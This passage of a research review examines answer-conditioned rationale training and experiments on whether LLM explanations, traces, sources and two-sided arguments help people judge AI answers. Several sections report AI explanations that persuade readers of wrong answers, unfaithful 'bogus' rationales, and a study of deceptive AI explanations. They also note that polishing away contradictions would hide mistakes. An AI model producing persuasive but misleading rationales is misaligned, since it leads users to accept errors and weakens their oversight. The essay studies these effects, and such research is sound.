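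A review of such methods, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), concludes that extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. The student still has to work something out from an error message about a failed attempt, but it can memorise a full derivation that includes the final answer.

### When showing the answer helps

A rationale written from a known answer can be useful when the task needs little derivation and the teacher model could not do it unaided. In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, Rao (2026) trained a model with about 3 billion parameters to classify factory inspection images, using 18 to 30 labelled images per task. GPT-4.1 received each image with its label and explained what in the image supported the label. For a weld with gas pores, it described scattered round dark spots and wrote that a crack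 would have appeared as a sharp jagged line.

Adding these explanations raised accuracy across four tasks by 1.7 to 4.4 points over training on labels alone. But on one task, repeating each labelled example four times worked better than adding explanations. The explanations probably helped by connecting each label to visible features.

Rao argues that showing the teacher the label is essential, because training on traces from a teacher that had to guess the label reduced accuracy on one task by 17.8 points. But that teacher was a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was right only 24% of the time on that task. Rao also kept its wrong answers in the training data. Removing them, as rejection sampling does, would have made the comparison fairer but left very few examples.

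STaR's gain on common-sense questions also came from a weak model and a task with short rationales. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, adding hinted traces, written with the answer given, for problems the model had failed reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. Nearly half of the training traces were hinted. In STaR's common-sense experiment, the model answered 78.2% of the training questions unaided, and hints supplied traces for another 8.5%.

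Lee and colleagues found no clear harm on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and they suggest that such questions need little derivation. Peng and colleagues' results cast doubt on this as a general rule. Their Qwen3-8B fell from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after answer-conditioned training. Lee and colleagues measured 41.9% for the same model on these questions before any such training. If their test gave the model less opportunity to reason, it could also have hidden some of the harm.

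Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, also found harm on multiple-choice questions. They compared several ways of using DeepSeek V4 to teach three small models to answer MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and gives up to ten options per question. They illustrate the methods by finding the perimeter of a rectangle whose sides are 3 and 2. A direct trace multiplies the sides and wrongly gives 6. An explained answer starts over from the right option and calculates 2(3 + 2) = 10. A corrected trace includes the original mistake, a note that the product is the area, and the sum of the four sides.

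Students trained on explained answers for every question did worse than students trained on direct traces, even though the prompt asked the teacher to write as if solving each question from scratch. Correcting only the wrong traces gave an average accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for direct traces that included the teacher's mistakes. The advantage disappeared when the students had half as many tokens for reasoning, so it may be noise. Unlike the other answer-conditioned traces, corrected traces begin with an attempt the teacher made before it knew the answer. The student therefore sees a real mistake and its correction, although the teacher wrote the correction only after seeing the answer.

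## Whether showing a rationale makes people accept an answer

Premise 3 is that people accept correct answers that come with a checked rationale. Researchers have mostly tested a simpler version, in which people see a model's answers with or without an unchecked rationale. A rationale usually makes people accept more right answers, but it often makes them accept more wrong ones too, so the size of each increase matters.

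### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose people who see only a model's answers accept 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares these rates with those for two hypothetical rationales. The last two columns show how often people judge answers correctly, by accepting right ones or rejecting wrong ones, with a weak model and a strong one.

| What people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Judged correctly if the model is right 50% of the time | Judged correctly if it is right 90% of the time |
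|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% | 59% |
| Persuasive rationale | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 55% | 75% |
| Informative rationale | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% | 69% |

The persuasive rationale increases acceptance of right answers the most, but it does not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It would look best in a study that tested only right answers. It would also look best in a study that counted correct judgements of the strong model's answers, because that model is usually right. People would do even better by accepting all of that model's answers unread, which would make 90% of their judgements correct.

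A developer with a strong model might therefore prefer the persuasive rationale if mistakes do little harm, but the informative one is safer if they do a lot. Among 1,000 answers from the strong model, 100 are wrong, and people would accept 70 of those with the persuasive rationale and 40 with the informative one.

### Explanations and sources for factual answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both rates. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants read a response from a fictional model called Theta and then gave their own answer. Theta was right four times and wrong four times. In each group of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation,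 one with links to three sources and one with both.

ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend, so they were answer-conditioned post hoc rationales.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
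| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a bare answer raised people's agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. This supports their conclusion that explanations increase reliance on both. But the gap between agreement with right and wrong answers also grew by 6.4 points, so explanations may have helped people tell them apart. That benefit is uncertain because the two increases did not differ significantly, and agreement with wrong answers was already so high that it had less room to rise.

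Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask Theta a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65.3% wanted to ask one if they had seen no explanation, compared with 27.6% if they had read one. After a right answer, the figures were 71.4% and 28.2%. In an ordinary conversation, some of the questions people no longer wanted to ask might have exposed the mistake.

Many readers also think a rationale describes how the model works. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as showing, at least in part, how it had reached its answers. Three participants, who all knew a lot about language models, rejected this idea.

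Sources improved discrimination by 16.2 points over the bare answer, much more than explanations did, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. People who click may be more careful in general, so reading the sources may explain only part of this gap. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give a claim little support.

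People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation then put the country's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The two sets of explanations covered different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

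Most people still agreed with an answer even when its explanation contradicted it. The contradictions were still a useful warning. A system that revises rejected drafts could remove them without correcting the answer, which would make readers less likely to notice the mistake.

### Explanations and traces for hard exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow some of the reasoning but would seldom reach the answer themselves. Kambhampati also led the position paper that defends premise 1.

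Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw the answer alone, the second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth saw a post hoc rationale, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote the texts for these last two groups from the problem and R1's answer, without the trace.

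One problem is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The function's values at x and −x add up to x² cos x, so the integral equals that of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. R1's trace includes this symmetry rule, doubts about it and a second derivation before the end of the calculation. V3's post hoc rationale gives the derivation once. On screen, this rationale followed the words "This answer may be correct because", a hedge that could have made it less persuasive than a typical chatbot explanation.

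| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | not asked |
| Post hoc rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
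| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues call the traces and post hoc rationales "persuasive but not informative", and say that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They relate this to earlier research, including a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right.

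Palod and colleagues' own figures do not fit this reading well. Post hoc rationales raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Raw traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as two-sided arguments did. Palod and colleagues also write that only two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, but the summaries did this too.

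The researchers' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their introduction says that traces and post hoc rationales significantly increased it. In their results, however, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with post hoc rationales, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

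These figures cannot establish the opposite conclusion either. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the 9.8-point gain in discrimination from post hoc rationales would have a margin of error of about ±19 points, and the 14.8-point gain from traces has a similar margin. The evidence for the rise in acceptance of right answers is slightly stronger, but the rise is only just larger than what chance could easily produce.

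The significance tests in the appendix use two-sided arguments as the baseline. People made more correct judgements with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with post hoc rationales than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017). These are two of twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and the researchers report no correction for multiple comparisons. The appendix also gives simpler estimates of these two differences, and their margins of error include zero.

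Palod and colleagues did not test whether showing people a post hoc rationale or a trace changed their judgements compared with showing the answer alone, which they would need to do to support their claim that these texts persuade without informing. They did compare traces with two-sided arguments, and found almost no difference in accuracy (p = 0.933).

### Texts that feel helpful

The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about asking readers whether they understand. Post hoc rationales scored best, although V3 wrote them without seeing how R1 reached its answers. The traces R1 wrote before answering scored worst, but nobody tested whether they were faithful. Bhambri and colleagues found a similar preference when they asked people about clarity.

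People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful and 35.6% of the others. Calculations from the published percentages show that, with helpful traces, people accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a difference of about 4 points. With unhelpful traces, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, a difference of about 30 points.

Nearly all the benefit of showing traces therefore came from the ones readers disliked. R1 may have written more confused traces for problems it got wrong, which would have given people a reason to reject those answers, but nobody measured this. If R1 did, a fluent rationale written afterwards would remove a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, and so would fixing the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' explanations.

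The post hoc rationales showed the opposite pattern. Discrimination was about 19 points for the ones people found helpful and zero for the rest, though the latter group had only 34 judgements. People who find a rationale helpful are therefore not always easier to mislead.

### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation gives readers the best case its writer can make for and against an answer. For the integral, V3 had to argue against a correct answer. It wrote that someone might mistake the function for an odd one or calculate a later integral as −1 instead of 1, but R1's solution contained neither mistake. A reader who knows calculus can dismiss these suggestions, but others learn only that solutions to such problems can go wrong.

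Compared with post hoc rationales, two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3. If the arguments had only created general doubt, the two drops would have been similar. The larger drop for wrong answers suggests that the arguments carried some information, but with these sample sizes the difference could be chance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea earlier with ChatGPT and 80 people, 16 in each condition. Participants checked claims that other people had written to be deceptive, although half were true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In its argument against the claim, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as evidence of a second visit and said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict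 "more than 13".

A bad argument against a claim is useful because it suggests that there is no good one. Two-sided explanations fail when the writer is equally convincing on both sides.

People who saw ordinary one-sided explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was right about them, but only 35% when it was wrong. Without help, people judged 61% and 49% of the same two groups of claims correctly. Two-sided explanations significantly reduced this reliance on wrong explanations, but they did not make people significantly more accurate overall than reading Wikipedia passages did.

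Readers of the Wikipedia passages judged 79% of claims correctly where ChatGPT was right and 54% where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, almost the same as the 74% for readers of one-sided explanations. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the explanation readers' gains from following it on those made up for their losses on the rest, as in the invented example of the strong model. Passage readers were better at telling when ChatGPT was right or wrong, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with about one minute for explanation readers.

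### When a rationale improves judgement

The strongest result in favour of rationales comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, so that ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Twenty people saw the questions with only ChatGPT-5's answers, and another 20 also saw its explanations.

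The explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, people chose the right answer in 47.5% of cases, up from 27.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above ChatGPT-5's 60% on these questions. Explanations by human experts helped less, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

An experiment with visual puzzles gave a different result. In it, 27 people picked the missing piece of a pattern, saw an AI system's choice, and then saw an explanation, either in writing or as a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the choice. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

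An LSAT question is a short written argument, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the passage. Matching sentences to a grid of shapes may be harder. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the model. The LSAT groups were also small, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for two different outcomes, which looks like a copying error in one of them. The result should be replicated before developers rely on it.

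Palod and colleagues' data give some support to the idea that rationales help readers who can check them. Post hoc rationales raised the share of correct judgements from 47.4% to 61.0% among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, but only from 46.7% to 51.2% among those who said they could not solve it. Raw traces, however, helped both groups by similar amounts.

### Readers who know something the model does not

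Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that rationales made people's judgements worse on questions of common sense. People are the experts on such questions, so they should do best there if being able to check a rationale is what helps. The researchers chose 100 questions from two datasets, one about social situations and one about everyday knowledge, and took the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a short rationale for each answer and another against it. Five people then rated each combination of answer and rationale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

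| Rationale shown | Social: right answers | Social: wrong answers | Everyday: right answers | Everyday: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Supporting | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Opposing | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting rationales made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 to 1.03 points on social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on everyday questions. Showing arguments for and against an answer also narrowed the gap, so it is not a reliable remedy when readers already have a good idea of the answer.

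Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than is needed. If someone argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio in private, a listener may wonder whether the answer is less obvious than it seemed. The rating scale may have added to this effect. The prompt asked GPT-4o to explain why an answer was plausible, and "plausible" was also the label for a rating of 3. A reader who accepted that label from the rationale would move a high rating down towards 3 and a low one up.

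This experiment measured how people rated answers, not whether they accepted them, and people still rated the right answers higher on average than the wrong ones. The ratings without rationales came from different people in an earlier study. For social questions, the overall change in ratings with supporting rationales was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069), but that test pooled right and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

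Palta and colleagues also had 17 language models rate the same answers. Supporting rationales raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's. If a developer uses a model to check rationales, they may therefore sway the model more than they would sway customers.

People can also know something about a particular case that the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates a company would hire. Gemini 2.5 Pro made recommendations from ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the last 20 of the 40 candidates, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

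Participants agreed with 77.3% of the recommendations for these candidates when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. These reductions are small, but they occurred even though participants had made their own decision before seeing the recommendation. Reasoning that was sound given the two ratings Gemini had could still support the wrong decision, and a checker with only those two ratings would have no grounds to reject it.

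## Whether a right rationale wins more acceptance than a wrong one

Premise 3 is about rationales that have passed a check, but readers may not care whether a rationale is correct. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, give an example in which a false rationale led people to a right answer. Five people were asked whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of Black American writers and artists in the 1920s. A language model's rationale wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888 instead of 1899. After they read it, the majority answer changed from no to yes.

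### The experiment the question requires

To measure how much correctness affects acceptance, an experiment has to vary the answer and the rationale separately. The triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm shows the possible combinations.

| Answer | Correct rationale | Incorrect rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm (right) | The longest side is √169 = 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | The longest side is always 4 less than the other two together, so it is 13, and the total is 30 |
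| 33 cm (wrong) | None exists | The longest side is √169 = 16, and 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 |

The key measure is how much more often people accept right answers when the rationale is correct than when it is incorrect. If the difference is close to zero, a developer gains little acceptance by making rationales correct, although checking them may still help catch wrong answers.

No correct rationale exists for 33 cm, because an answer proved by true steps must be right. In forecasts and moral judgements, good evidence can support a conclusion that turns out to be wrong, so an experiment on those questions can include all four combinations of right or wrong answers and right or wrong rationales.

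Researchers cannot use the rationales that models write in normal use to separate the effect of a right rationale on acceptance from the effect of a right answer, because wrong rationales mostly accompany wrong answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, examined 180 rationales that GPT-5.4 had written for reasoning questions. Of the 60 for wrong answers, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 30 contained wrong conclusions. The 120 for right answers contained almost no such errors.

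Suppose a model gives 80 right answers, 70 with correct rationales and 10 with incorrect ones, and 20 wrong answers, all with incorrect rationales. Suppose also that readers ignore the rationales and accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They will then accept 80% of the answers that have correct rationales and only 53% of the answers that have incorrect ones. A researcher who compared these figures would wrongly attribute the 27-point difference to the correctness of the rationales.

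Looking only at right answers removes only part of the problem, because a model probably reasons badly more often on hard questions, which readers also find hard to judge. The experiment therefore has to show people the same right answer, giving some a correct rationale and others an incorrect one.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts only three studies that directly manipulated the correctness of explanations. Others came close but did not compare correct explanations with incorrect ones. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), explanations always supported the model's answer, and the paper suggests future research comparing bad explanations of right answers with good explanations of wrong ones. The first part of *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) included only two images with low-quality explanations, too few to analyse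 as a group.

### Errors inserted into moral reasoning

The experiment closest to the required design is in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It used 400 social situations, each with an image and a short description, from a dataset whose annotators labelled the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step reasoning towards a "right" verdict, meaning one that matched the annotators' label, and towards a wrong one.

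Park and colleagues left the reasoning for some situations unaltered and inserted one error into the rest. The error was an omission that removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction that reversed such a step, or a hallucination that added a plausible detail found in neither the image nor the description. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in hedged versions and "definitely" in confident ones.

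Eight hundred people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, each saw one situation with one piece of reasoning. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Right verdict: agreement | Right verdict: reported an error | Wrong verdict: agreement | Wrong verdict: reported an error |
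|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 5.86 | 4% | 2.54 | 27% |
| Omission | 5.15 | 31% | 2.81 | 48% |
| Contradiction | 4.62 | 55% | 2.45 | 82% |
| Hallucination | 4.68 | 51% | 2.07 | 78% |

Agreement with right verdicts was 0.7 points lower when the reasoning had an omission and about 1.2 points lower when it had a contradiction or hallucination. Park and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, but the margins in their main results suggest about 0.3 points for each, so all three differences are probably real. Even with a contradiction, average agreement stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

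The table comes from the paper's appendix. The main analysis averages agreement over right and wrong verdicts, which makes correctness seem less important. Omissions lowered this average only from 4.21 to 4.00, and Park and colleagues describe agreement as largely unchanged. But agreement fell by 0.71 points for right verdicts and rose by 0.27 for wrong ones.

Correct reasoning also helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They agreed with right verdicts more than wrong ones by 3.3 points when the reasoning had no inserted error, and by 2.2 to 2.6 points when it had one. Inserted errors mostly reduced agreement with right verdicts, perhaps because agreement with wrong ones was already low.

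These results do not fit well with Park and colleagues' conclusion that people often judge reasoning by whether they agree with the verdict. Their evidence is that participants who missed an inserted error agreed with the verdict more (4.08) than those who reported one (3.30). But people who disagree with a verdict may look harder for a mistake, or assume there must be one. When no error had been inserted, 27% still reported an error if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% if it was right. Some of that 27% may have been correct, since reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict can contain a mistake the researchers did not check for.

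Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. Participants had to look for an error before they rated the verdict, which probably made errors count for more than they would in ordinary reading. Each situation also appeared with only one kind of reasoning, so comparing correct with incorrect reasoning partly means comparing different situations. With about 100 situations for each kind of reasoning, the two sets should differ little on average if the researchers assigned situations at random.

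Moral verdicts also differ from most factual answers because people have opinions about right and wrong before they read any reasoning, as they do on common-sense questions. A rationale could matter more to a reader who has no idea whether a factual answer is right, but that reader is also less able to spot errors in it. Participants could find an invented detail by looking at the picture, whereas someone who has never heard of the Harlem Renaissance cannot tell that its date is wrong. The findings about contradictions should carry over best to factual answers, because a reader can find contradictions in the text alone.

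### Wrong explanations of right advice

Other researchers have attached wrong explanations to correct advice on tasks that people find difficult. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that most earlier work studied wrong advice, even though an explanation can be wrong when the advice is right. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Its experiment had 136 participants, who identified birds with an AI system's help. Wrong explanations made them less accurate, and non-experts suffered most, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

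Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found that misleading explanations similarly influenced people's decisions in logic puzzles, although the advice was accurate. They call this an "XAI halo effect".

Accuracy in such studies reflects people's final choices, so it is closer to acceptance than a rating of clarity is. But a wrong explanation can lower accuracy by making people reject right advice, and a bad one can raise it by alerting them to wrong advice. Only the first effect bears on the key quantity.

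A bad explanation may be no more persuasive than none. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) had people rate their belief in health-related statements before and after an AI system gave its judgement. Judgements with bad explanations changed people's beliefs about as much as judgements with no explanation. More plausible explanations had a somewhat larger effect, but it was small compared with the effect of receiving any AI advice at all. An explanation can be plausible without being correct, so a false one that sounded right might have worked just as well as a true one.

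In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI system when it gave a "bogus" explanation, meaning a plausible but unfaithful one, than when it gave none. The comparison leaves out good explanations, so it doesn't show whether a right rationale wins more acceptance than a wrong one. Participants also tended to follow their own intuitions.

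People sometimes notice when an argument does not support its conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that readers found deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid.

### What readers carry into later decisions

Accepting a right answer for a wrong reason does no immediate harm, but the reader may use the reason again. Someone who believes that the longest side of a right triangle is always 4 cm less than the sum of the other two will accept 30 cm for the first triangle. For a triangle with legs of 3 cm and 4 cm, the same rule gives a longest side of 3 cm instead of 5 cm.

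Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested for this kind of harm with 160 people, who classified buildings by architectural style. Wrong explanations of correct advice made people less accurate while they worked with the AI system, and worse at the task when they later did it alone. The researchers call this a misinformation effect and conclude that participants had inferred flawed strategies from the explanations, so the harm went beyond rejecting good advice.

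A study that measured only acceptance would miss this harm. A wrong explanation that gives a simple, memorable rule could even score higher than a correct one that lists exceptions. A developer who wants people to accept the current answer may not care, but a school or hospital that trains staff with the same system would care.

Joshi and colleagues studied how rationales from three older models, including an early version of GPT-3, affected people's decisions. People answered a question, read a model's rationale for it and answered again. The researchers called a rationale useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the majority was wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, the researchers could not tell whether the rationale had helped.

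| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 15% | 55% | 30% |

These categories do not establish Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that many rationales misled people. A rationale counts as "not useful" even if people were already wrong and it failed to correct them. The models were wrong on 33% to 44% of the questions, so many rationales supported a wrong answer.

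The researchers then tested people on related questions. For example, a rationale about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland gives the area of each, 68 and 85 acres. A reader can use the same figures to answer whether the Kremlin is bigger. Useful rationales made people more accurate on related questions, while those in the "not useful" group often made them less accurate than before. That drop is better evidence that some rationales misled people. Rationales written by people helped the most.

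Joshi and colleagues also analysed which properties made rationales useful. Readers seemed able to ignore invented statements unrelated to the question. A single false statement may therefore have little effect on acceptance, even though it makes a rationale strictly incorrect. The effect probably depends on whether the reader relies on the step that contains the error.

### Measuring whether readers can catch mistakes

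Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define *error verifiability* as how well a rationale enables a reader to judge whether an answer is correct. Their measure divides answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether readers judge it correctly without the rationale. It then averages the share of correct judgements that readers make with the rationale in each group:

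v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here v₁ covers wrong answers that readers had misjudged without the rationale, and v₂ covers wrong answers they had judged correctly without it. The terms v₃ and v₄ cover the same two cases for right answers. A reader who accepts everything misjudges every wrong answer and judges every right one correctly, so v = ¼ (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, however accurate the model is. Like discrimination, the measure gives no credit for simply agreeing with a model that is usually right. Because the four groups count equally, each answer in a smaller group gets more weight.

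Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of rationales on 19 university students, using 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's written solution. With about 150 judgements in each condition, chance could easily produce this difference.

The students had little need of the solutions. They had to pass a test to take part, which involved judging a model's solutions and finding the errors. They had up to four minutes per problem, and their pay depended mainly on accuracy. People who can work out an answer themselves gain little from reading a solution, even a correct one.

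The researchers then rewrote solutions and explanations from three small models without changing the answers. Three kinds of rewriting changed only the style. In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compared the text with other attempts at the same problem and added warnings where they disagreed. In *oracle-rephrase*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each factual claim, and the rewritten text marked the claims Claude had flagged. The table gives the average change in error verifiability over the three models, in hundredths.

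| Rewriting | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | General knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional style | +1.7 | −2.6 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Numbered steps | +1.1 | −3.1 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Simpler language | +0.2 | −6.6 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +4.2 | +5.3 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| Oracle-rephrase | not tested | not tested | +6.6 | +4.4 |

Simpler language was the most harmful change on school mathematics. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of wrong answers that raters detected from 56% to 37%, counting only answers that had fooled them when they saw no solution. Reflect-and-rephrase raised this share to 63%. Adding uncertain language only where a model had low confidence did not reliably help, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

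The raters in all these rewriting tests were language models. On the students' problems, the models' judgements agreed only moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). People might respond differently to simpler language in particular because, unlike models, they get tired.

Oracle-rephrase succeeded because a stronger model found false claims and readers learned about them from the new text. A developer with access to such a model could instead use it to correct or withhold the answer.

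Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have lower error verifiability. They suggest that training models to produce responses people prefer makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. But more accurate models also make most of their remaining mistakes on harder questions, where mistakes are harder to find however the explanation is written.

### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

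In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang and colleagues changed only the format of each rationale. Some participants read it as organised text, while others saw a graph in which boxes held premises and conclusions, and lines showed which statements supported or opposed others. For each of 15 questions, the 204 participants gave an answer, saw the rationale and could then change their answer. Five of the rationales supported wrong answers.

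On verbal logic problems, graphs reduced the rate at which people followed wrong rationales by 14 points. On the harder of these problems, graphs reduced it by 20 points and made people 18 points more likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. But on visual pattern puzzles, graphs made people reject right answers 19 points more often and correct wrong ones 23 points less often.

A plausible reason is that a verbal problem states its facts in sentences, so a reader can compare each box with the problem. In the visual puzzles, the boxes described shapes in words, and readers had to match those words to the picture. Participants asked for the relevant parts of the picture to be highlighted, which would have made the matching easier.

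People rated the graphs less satisfying on the verbal problems, where the graphs helped, and more satisfying and helpful on the visual puzzles, where they did harm. Since wrong rationales came only with wrong answers, the experiment measures how format affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether people accept a right answer more often when its reasoning is correct.

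### When errors reduce acceptance

An error can reduce acceptance only if it makes the reader doubt the answer, and some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others. Park and colleagues' participants reported 69% of contradictions and 66% of hallucinations but only 39% of omissions, averaged over right and wrong verdicts. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six current models, so readers may miss many of the errors in real rationales. Some omissions are harmless, however, because people leave out steps they consider obvious.

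Model judges have the same weakness, though instructions can reduce it. When Park and colleagues asked model judges only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judges caught 31% of omissions. Giving them definitions of the three error types raised this to 79%, without increasing false alarms on reasoning with no inserted error. Telling them to look especially for omissions raised it to 90%, but they also flagged half of the reasoning with no inserted error. The human participants did not get these definitions, so it is unknown whether people would improve as much.

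Fluent reasoning can make errors harder to notice without making people more likely to agree with the answer. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of confident reasoning and 47.0% of neutral reasoning, but agreed with the verdicts about equally. These percentages seem to include reasoning with no inserted error, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms.

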